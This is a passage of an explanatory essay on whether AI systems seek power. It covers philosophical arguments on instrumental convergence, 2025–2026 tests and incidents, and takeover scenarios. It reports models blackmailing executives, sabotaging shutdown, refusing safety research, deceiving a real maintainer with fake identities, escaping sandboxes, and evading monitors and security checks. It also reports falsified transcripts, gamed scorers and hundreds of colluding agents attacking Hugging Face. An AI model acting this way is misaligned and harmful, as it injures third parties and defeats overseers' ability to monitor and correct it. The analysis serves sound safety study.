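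Changing only the number of harmless states means that an AI that would probably have resisted shutdown will now probably choose dreamland, where it counts sheep. A natural objection is that no sensible AI would care which sheep it was counting, so the ten dreamland states should share a single value. Dreamland is then best one time in six again. But by the same reasoning, if the AI doesn't care which way the grid runs, the other five states should also share a value, and shutdown is best one time in two.

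So the odds depend on which differences matter to the AI, and that depends on its goals. But the counting argument was supposed to work without any knowledge of those goals.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most AI systems would enter Dreamland, developers can remove the threat by teaching AI about Dreamland, so the threat doesn't last. If they say that an AI would see through the trick, they give up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer. Dreamland probably wouldn't work as a real safety measure, since an AI whose goal is to keep the lights on achieves nothing by counting sheep, however many states one draws, but that reason also depends on the AI's goal.

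Counting arguments confirm what the coffee machine example showed, that a machine can avoid shutdown without a built-in drive to survive. They don't establish how likely any real machine is to do so.

### From helpful to catastrophic

Thorstad also objects more broadly that Bostrom's thesis conflates claims of very different strength. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that some things, such as power, would help an agent reach its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The argument for existential risk requires a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

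An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek total control over humanity, partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

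The argument that an AI will seek power because power would be helpful also assumes that it will take any good opportunity to advance its goal. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that a perfect maximiser would want to control nearly everything. Somebody who wants all things to be red and somebody who wants all things to be cubes could in theory agree on red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them. Real systems need not be like this. Grace imagines an AI made of a huge number of simple rules about what to do in each situation, which could reliably tidy a house without ever looking for new ways to make it tidier. She expects customers to want AI with some initiative, but not so much that it causes expensive surprises, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. That seems plausible for housework, but it is less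 reassuring about AI agents that companies sell for their ability to work out how to do long tasks on their own.

Another way to bridge the gap is to argue that AI will end up with badly wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. An agent rewarded when few tomato plants looked dry put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But small errors would not cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that this harm hardly counted.

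Thorstad thinks language models are unlikely to go so far wrong, because they understand what people mean. He tested this with a scenario of Russell's in which an AI gives everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

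The answer is good evidence that the model knew what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of how a model would behave with a real laboratory and a real target to meet. Thorstad himself notes that an AI with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

### Thorstad's other objections to the theorem

Besides Dreamland, Thorstad has two objections to using the theorem as evidence of catastrophe, one of which he calls premise shifting. Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe requires one about disempowering humanity. An AI trying to disempower people would resist shutdown, but so might an AI with no such aim. Turner and colleagues define power as being in a good position to reach one's goals, which an AI could want in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather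 resources at the expense of others.

This is a fair criticism, though avoiding shutdown matters more than Thorstad allows. If an AI prevents its operators from shutting it down, they can no longer use the remedy LeCun relies on, even if the AI's only goal is to save the whales.

The other objection is that shuffled values are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do if somebody rearranged them doesn't affect its behavior. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't conclude that he came close to being one. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of shuffles in which he does something terrible, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. He argues that a superintelligent AI could likewise learn decent values reliably,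 even from imperfect training.

This is probably his most damaging objection, because it applies even if nobody can build a Dreamland. Everything then depends on whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably as an ordinary upbringing shapes a person's. Carlsmith doubts it, because developers using current methods search for systems that score well on something measurable, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives those systems end up with.

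### Would random desires lead to power?

Gallow concedes much more to Bostrom than Thorstad does. He considers a superintelligent agent named Sia and grants that she has desires, although most technology works without any, and that they are drawn at random from all possible desires. He still finds less convergence than Bostrom claimed.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to make it, because he would rather have the time and he might well fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal were to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind or hoard resources would only delay the milk.

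Gallow then works out what Sia would tend to choose if her desires were random. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, because every set of desires that makes one act better is matched by an equally likely set that makes the other better. He finds some biases when she has more options or makes a sequence of choices. She tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, since a gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes and is therefore rarely the highest. She also tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

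A preference for more choices can differ from a preference for power, though the two sound similar. Thorstad notes, in discussing Gallow's work, that disempowering humanity might reduce an AI's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to deal with.

Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would have to give up little to gain power. He answers that how much it gives up depends on what it wants, so they are guessing at the desires of Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence. He dismisses the objection too quickly, because an AI that could make a billion dollars in an afternoon would give up only that afternoon, whatever it had planned to do with the time. The milk example also works largely because the errand is so short. An AI running a power grid for decades would have much longer to benefit from whatever it acquired.

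Other philosophers doubt even the parts of the thesis that Gallow accepts. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do anything its own goals require. They may be right about rationality, but an AI that plans ahead could still foresee that losing its goal tomorrow would leave today's goal unfulfilled. Sharadin (2024) concludes that instrumental convergence gives people no reason to be scared. He argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments based on it need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts he examines undermine the frightening conclusion.

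### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the critics have overlooked something true. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, which means they weight how much they like each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Their preferences are random. A position gives an agent more power, in his sense, if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. "Wider" can be made precise in several ways, which lead to different results.

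| Position A gives more power than position B if... | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers everything that B offers, and more | It is more likely to choose A |
| A extends what B offers in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| A would offer everything that B offers, and more, if one relabelled the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A would extend what B offers in every direction if one relabelled the outcomes | It is more likely to choose A |

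Extra money, energy or computing power might expand what an agent can achieve in every direction, at least approximately. If so, an agent with any preferences at all would want them and would accept a small enough risk to get them. With some idealisation, the same reasoning applies to survival. Destruction leaves an AI with only one prospect, which is whatever happens without it. If the AI survives, it could get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and it also has other options.

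These results are limited because most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose an AI can influence ten possible outcomes in one of two ways. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% chance. Nobody can predict which option the AI will take without knowing something about what it wants. If it is happy with every outcome but one, it should rule that one out, because it will then certainly be happy. If only one outcome will satisfy it, it should make that outcome more likely, since ruling out another would leave its favourite with only an 11% chance.

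An AI's behaviour becomes easier to predict as it gets close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects it to tempt most agents of this kind unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides. Convergence may support rather few predictions about AI agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything like absolute power. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence that could realistically take over, and much less useful for the AI agents of 2026.

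Tarsney acknowledges that seeking power for oneself doesn't always mean taking it from others. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and nobody will give way. Tarsney also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, but he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

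### Which premises survive?

The dispute over convergence hardly affects three of Carlsmith's premises. Two of them, that companies can build powerful planning systems and that they have strong reasons to, depend on technology and markets, and events since 2021 have favoured both. His last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, is a value judgement. Someone who expected AI rulers to create a good future could reject it. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately.

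The premise about humanity losing power altogether has less support. It requires an AI willing to go that far, and Thorstad is right that neither the theorem nor the informal arguments establish that an AI would be. Carlsmith accepts that an AI might seek power and still be unwilling to harm people directly. The AI would also have to succeed, which depends on its abilities and on human defences as well as its goals.

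That leaves the two premises about misaligned power-seeking, which Carlsmith put at 40% and 65%. Thorstad and Gallow have made it hard to believe that nearly every goal would lead an AI to seize power, a claim that would give us reason to expect trouble from any small error in training without knowing anything else about the AI. But Thorstad argues against a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith requires only that some deployed systems seek power, in a world where some developers are much more careful than others. Carlsmith also acknowledged from the start that training hard against observable power-seeking might help a lot. Both premises could still be true, depending on the goals that training actually produces, which no theorem about random goals can settle.

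## What do tests and incidents show about the motives of AI systems?

Researchers infer an AI's goals from what it does in tests, because nobody can determine those goals by reading its code. Since the summer of 2026, they have also inferred them from what models did to real companies when tests went wrong. In those incidents, models lied to strangers, broke into computers and collected passwords that nobody had given them.

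The models may have been pursuing a task without regard to harm, or showing an early form of power-seeking. Sceptics suspect the behaviour is an artefact of the tests, which put models in strange situations with their safeguards off. The first two explanations can overlap, because a model that steals a password to finish a job gains power that someone else holds, much as Russell's coffee machine does when it presses the button. The more frightening possibility is a model that keeps collecting passwords after the job is done, or resists anyone who tries to take the job away.

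### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, experiments in which 16 models from several companies handled email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

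Critics replied that the model was playing a part, because the email scenario left it hardly any other way to avoid replacement and the executive's affair was so convenient that it seemed fictional. Anthropic's own results don't fit this explanation well. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. There was a stronger objection to the shutdown tests. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that o3 had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When they told o3 explicitly that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. Palisade later found that some other models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to.

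Anthropic's models from late 2025 onwards have hardly ever blackmailed anyone in these scenarios. This is encouraging, but it may partly be because newer models are better at recognizing tests and the scenarios are now well known.

In an April 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It confirmed no sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research and gave their reasons. These open refusals are a problem for researchers, but they are quite different from secret sabotage. Both models could tell a test from real use when asked, so the result is weaker evidence of how they behave outside tests.

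### A test that reached real people

Three months later, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a cyber range. AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally stop these models from carrying out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

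In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

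AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents in some other runs behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI thought this unnecessary for models whose training was supposed to teach them that.

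### Anthropic's four incidents

In September, Anthropic reviewed four of its own incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models gained access to strangers' systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Mythos 5 did the most. It published malicious software in a public library that programmers worldwide use. Fifteen outside systems, which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms checking new software, installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter that firm's database. Along the way, the model needed a phone number to open an account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. This is a clear example of an instrumental goal, because the exercise had nothing to do with money and the model sought it only to get past an obstacle several steps away from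 the target.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and downloaded and altered its users' records. An internal Anthropic research model lost its target when the machine switched off on schedule, and then broke into a nearby system belonging to an unrelated organisation. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

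The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read somebody's personal information. An AI that wanted access for its own sake would presumably not have kept trying to end the task.

Anthropic diagnosed two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It did not find that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise.

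### Did the models think it was real?

These models write running notes, called a chain of thought, as they work. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its notes that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July Anthropic largely took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

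Several experiments suggest that Mythos 5 changed its mind during the run about whether its actions could affect anything real. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the surrounding story, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only 1% of the time. The researchers also paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it said yes in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the software, it almost never did.

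The researchers then replayed the moment of decision with stronger signs that the target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it took the harmful step about as often as before, in roughly 45%. It seems to have settled on the plan first and used the belief that it was in a simulation to justify it.

Two other results make the model look less determined. When Mythos 5 was told explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way of doing the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time three steps later. The model seems to have been carrying on with what it had started more than pursuing a settled ambition, which partly supports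 Human Progress's view that a model's scheming is a response to its immediate situation. This is little reassurance to the security firm, though, because a model on a long task is mostly carrying on with what it has already started.

AISI replayed its own incident in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) also found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement stops Mythos 5. The two teams used different scenarios and messages, so it is unclear how much certainty the model needs before it stops.

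In Thorstad's experiment, GPT-4o gave sensible moral reasons for not infecting everybody with cancer. Anthropic's test shows that a model can identify what is wrong with a plan when asked and still follow it. Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. The answer was no in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those 225 the model then carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

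Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It is harder to establish whether the model believed what it wrote. Its notes called the environment simulated in 234 steps. In 44 of those steps, one of the tools Anthropic used to translate the model's internal activity into words described the environment as real. The tool's output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic treats the result as a weak hint. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

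Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. In Anthropic's replays, it interacted with the company's site 69% of the time. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23%, nearly all of it reading, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

### Are newer models better?

Anthropic rebuilt the incidents as simulations and ran eight of its models through them. In one set, a model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted systems, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another set, a model could finish an ordinary programming job only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

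| Model, roughly from older to newer | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the fall from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a real improvement, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so the column is stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was very bad than that models are improving. The sandbox results are better evidence of a trend. None of these percentages measures how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work, because another AI ran each simulation and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour.

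Progress at one company doesn't carry over to others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In these simulations, Astra invented identities to deceive developers, as Mythos 5 had done to a real developer.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether the newer Claude models attack less because of better training or because of awareness of being tested. AISI found that the newer models said more often that they were in a test. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the scene was fake, and were less likely to do serious harm even when they did conclude this. If Anthropic's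 pattern holds in general, the improvement is real, but if AISI's does, some of it may disappear outside tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident took place at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's internal hacking tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Some agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

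The trouble started with tasks that the agents could not solve. No OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents seldom gave up. Some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Staff had seen signs of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what it meant. They rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, but the agents started a new message board within days.

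Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Most of them were looking for information about the program that would score their work. They had already found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they believed the program would also check how they had got them. It did not, so they could have handed in their answers days earlier and passed.

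Some of the agents' later behavior looks more like power-seeking than anything in Anthropic's cases. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues classified 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as interested in the scorer, and 66 as interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. One agent noted that the project had drifted from the original exercise.

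Survival, the first item on Bostrom's list, mattered much less to the agents. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One organiser agreed to such an experiment on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Another agent wanted to keep its large remaining budget but gave way under pressure from the others. But an army can seize territory even if its soldiers are willing to die, so these sacrifices are weak evidence of what the group as a whole might do.

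LeCun's remark that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" is only partly true. It fits the cases at Anthropic and AISI fairly well, since those prompts didn't put outside systems off limits. But OpenAI's agents were told to use one particular weakness in one particular program, and many wrote in their notes that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued.

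A few agents refused. One read the board, wrote that the others were "clearly unethical. We won't", and left. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. In some 1,300 transcripts, they found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did.

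They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through this material, and copies of that model had made up about 5% of the attackers. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. The counts of motives are therefore less certain than they look, though the scale of the attack is not in doubt.

### Concealment and cooperation

An AI with plans of its own would have good reason to hide them and to find allies if it could. The incidents differ widely in how much the AI concealed and whether it sought allies.

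| Incident | Concealment | Cooperation between agents |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test | An agent used false identities and disguised its earlier activity when challenged | An agent left public offers of help and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence | Each agent worked alone |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in small trials | About 1,200 agents shared discoveries and divided up the work |

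OpenAI's agents put much effort into falsifying the record of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the falsification was always meant to deceive the automated scorer. Agents also evaded automatic security checks that blocked their next step. They rarely reasoned about how to escape human notice, and when they did, the reasoning was weak and mostly concerned Hugging Face's staff. The agent in AISI's test did deceive a person, but it did so to get its code approved. Investigators found no model hiding a long-term plan from its developers in any of these cases.

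Two results qualify Anthropic's finding of no concealment. One of its AI monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's notes, and about half of them when it could not. The notes had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Mythos 5 was also twice as likely to admit possible harm when a question came as a private note that operators would not read (27% versus 13%). Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was misleading anyone, but the result is much the same for people relying on the monitor.

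Cooperation on the scale of the Hugging Face attack is the most worrying item in the table, because it let the agents do things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another and believes the habit spread to agents that were supposed to be alone, so the cooperation probably did not begin as solidarity. The agents were also bad at judging whom to obey. One paused because it thought it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

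### Pleasing the grader

The exercise was meant to measure what OpenAI's agents could do, but they spent days trying to obtain a pass for tasks that many of them had concluded were impossible. They seem to have been trying to get a passing mark more than to do the job they were given.

Reinforcement learning can make an AI model favor what its grader rewards over what its users or developers want. In a July 2026 paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the rewarded behavior more often. The study covered one older model without the safety training that a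 released model would get, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in models that people use.

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face model, and that training then reinforced them. When Anthropic tested its released models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of them carried it out. But a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in an environment that encourages reward hacking carried it out in 38% of runs.

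A desire for high scores is mostly harmless in a weak AI system. In a strong one, it creates the derived motive that Russell described, because the surest way to get a high score is to control the scoring process. The Hugging Face agents had started to look for ways to do that. People are also part of that process when they review an AI's work or decide whether to retrain it, so controlling it could mean controlling them.

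Training can also have the opposite effect. Anthropic has exercises in which a task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns its reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. Anthropic released the version trained without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made a model lazy. It now calls dropping the exercises a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, a later copy trained with more of the exercises averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic's choice is a small example of what Carlsmith feared, that a worse-behaved system can look more attractive to deploy.

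### Which reading fits?

The tests themselves may have produced this behaviour, and the evidence for that is stronger than the headlines suggest. Every incident happened during a hacking exercise with safeguards off, and often the task had no permitted solution. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. When OpenAI tested models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, every model that did severe harm had correctly described the scene as fake in some way.

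These facts show that the tests made bad behaviour far more frequent than it would be in ordinary use, but they don't show that the behaviour is unreal. The maintainer and Hugging Face were real, and Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. Anthropic also suspects that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. That tendency would be dangerous in an AI moved from a simulator to a real power grid.

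Pursuit of a task without regard to harm explains most of the rest, including why one agent kept trying to quit, why another looked for money only to buy a phone number, and why a fresh reminder stopped Mythos 5. For OpenAI's agents, this explanation works only if the task includes getting a good mark. Power-seeking in the weak sense, as a means to a task, clearly occurred. Nobody has found a model that sought power for its own sake or tried to make its control last. The closest case is the group of agents that gathered access in case it proved useful.

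The readings make different predictions, and the most useful test is to give an agent the option to quit. Anthropic changed its internal research model's instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, then replayed the run from the point where the target disappeared. The model quit within four steps every time, though an agent that valued its access would have had a reason to stay. When the replay started from a later point, with the model already deciding whether the internet was real, it quit within ten steps only 40% of the time, so the option to quit has to come early.

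Another test would be to give agents what they were after and see whether they stop. OpenAI's agents, for example, could have been told that their answers already counted as a pass. If they were after a good mark, they should then have handed in the answers and left Hugging Face alone. If they had kept collecting passwords, that would be evidence of another motive, especially if they saved the passwords for later, unrelated tasks or hid them from the people in charge.

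The explanation that harmful behaviour is an artefact of the tests is the hardest to check, because a convincing fake target is difficult to build and using a real one is out of the question. The best evidence would come from records of ordinary work in which an agent meets an obstacle that nobody designed. If harmful shortcuts occur there at rates close to those in the simulations, the tests are not the cause. Anthropic has searched about 481 million of its internal transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found no further case as severe as its four. That search covered little ordinary use, and Anthropic's first search, of a much smaller set, had missed one of the four.

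The first two tests would be most useful on a whole group of agents, where the evidence for power-seeking is strongest. The obvious candidate is the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI has quarantined it, and by August even the company's own researchers could not run it.

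## Could an AI that wanted control get it and keep it?

OpenAI quarantined the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody would be able to do that in a takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a November 2026 lecture by Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation. Christiano said that after a takeover, anybody who tried to stop the AI systems, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

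An AI that wanted that much control would need to be able to get it, and then to keep it once people noticed.

### Speed, copies and a hidden plan

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that an AI could take control and keep it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists six abilities that would give an AI great power: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI that was very good at only the first could use it to acquire the others. In his scenario, such an AI hides its aims and prepares in secret, then acts openly once people can no longer stop it.

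Some of an AI's advantages wouldn't depend on thinking more deeply than people do. Bostrom imagines a mind like a human's but 10,000 times faster, that could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Software is also easy to copy. It takes decades to raise and train a human expert, but a company with one expert AI can run thousands of copies as soon as it has enough chips.

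Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more certain than Bostrom about how this would end. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a fictional AI, Sable, that escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI until machines can replace them. They don't expect events to follow this story. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against the best program, who can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make.

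The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because both players in chess start with the same pieces. The best program in the world would lose to a decent club player if it started with only its king and pawns, and many sceptics think a new AI would start at a similar disadvantage.

### Who would do the work?

*The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a May 2023 Understanding AI essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, argues that intelligence alone would not let an AI take over the world. Lee finds it entirely plausible that AI will match or surpass people at mental work, and that millions of AI programmers could greatly speed up AI research. But he says controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start without any of them. He was surprised that Nick Bostrom spent less than three pages on how a takeover might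 work in practice.

His main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could power a bomb, but he could not build one alone. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt. The bomb took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. An AI that thought of a new weapon would need the same kind of help, and it would also have to stop its helpers from keeping the weapon for themselves.

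Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton expect a superintelligence to get help by manipulating people. Lee replies that people trust old friends, people like themselves and people they meet in person. An AI has no friends or family and cannot meet anyone in person. It might trick gullible people into sending it money, but he thinks it would need co-conspirators who would work for months or years without telling their families. He finds it hard to imagine many people being that loyal to an AI.

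In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that small groups with modest advantages have sometimes conquered much larger societies within a few years, largely by exploiting local conflicts. Cortés didn't need his Tlaxcalan allies to be loyal to Spain, because they had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox greatly helped the Spanish, but Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without its help. However, Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all arrived with ships, guns and soldiers, which an AI would lack.

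Christiano similarly says that an AI could recruit people or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut the AI down, an ordinary person might not know whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing AI. This is a good answer to Lee's point about loyalty, since people who don't know they are helping an AI can't reveal it.

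An AI could also get help from other AIs, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. They could do the work of programmers, but the AI would still be short of electricians.

### Control that people hand over

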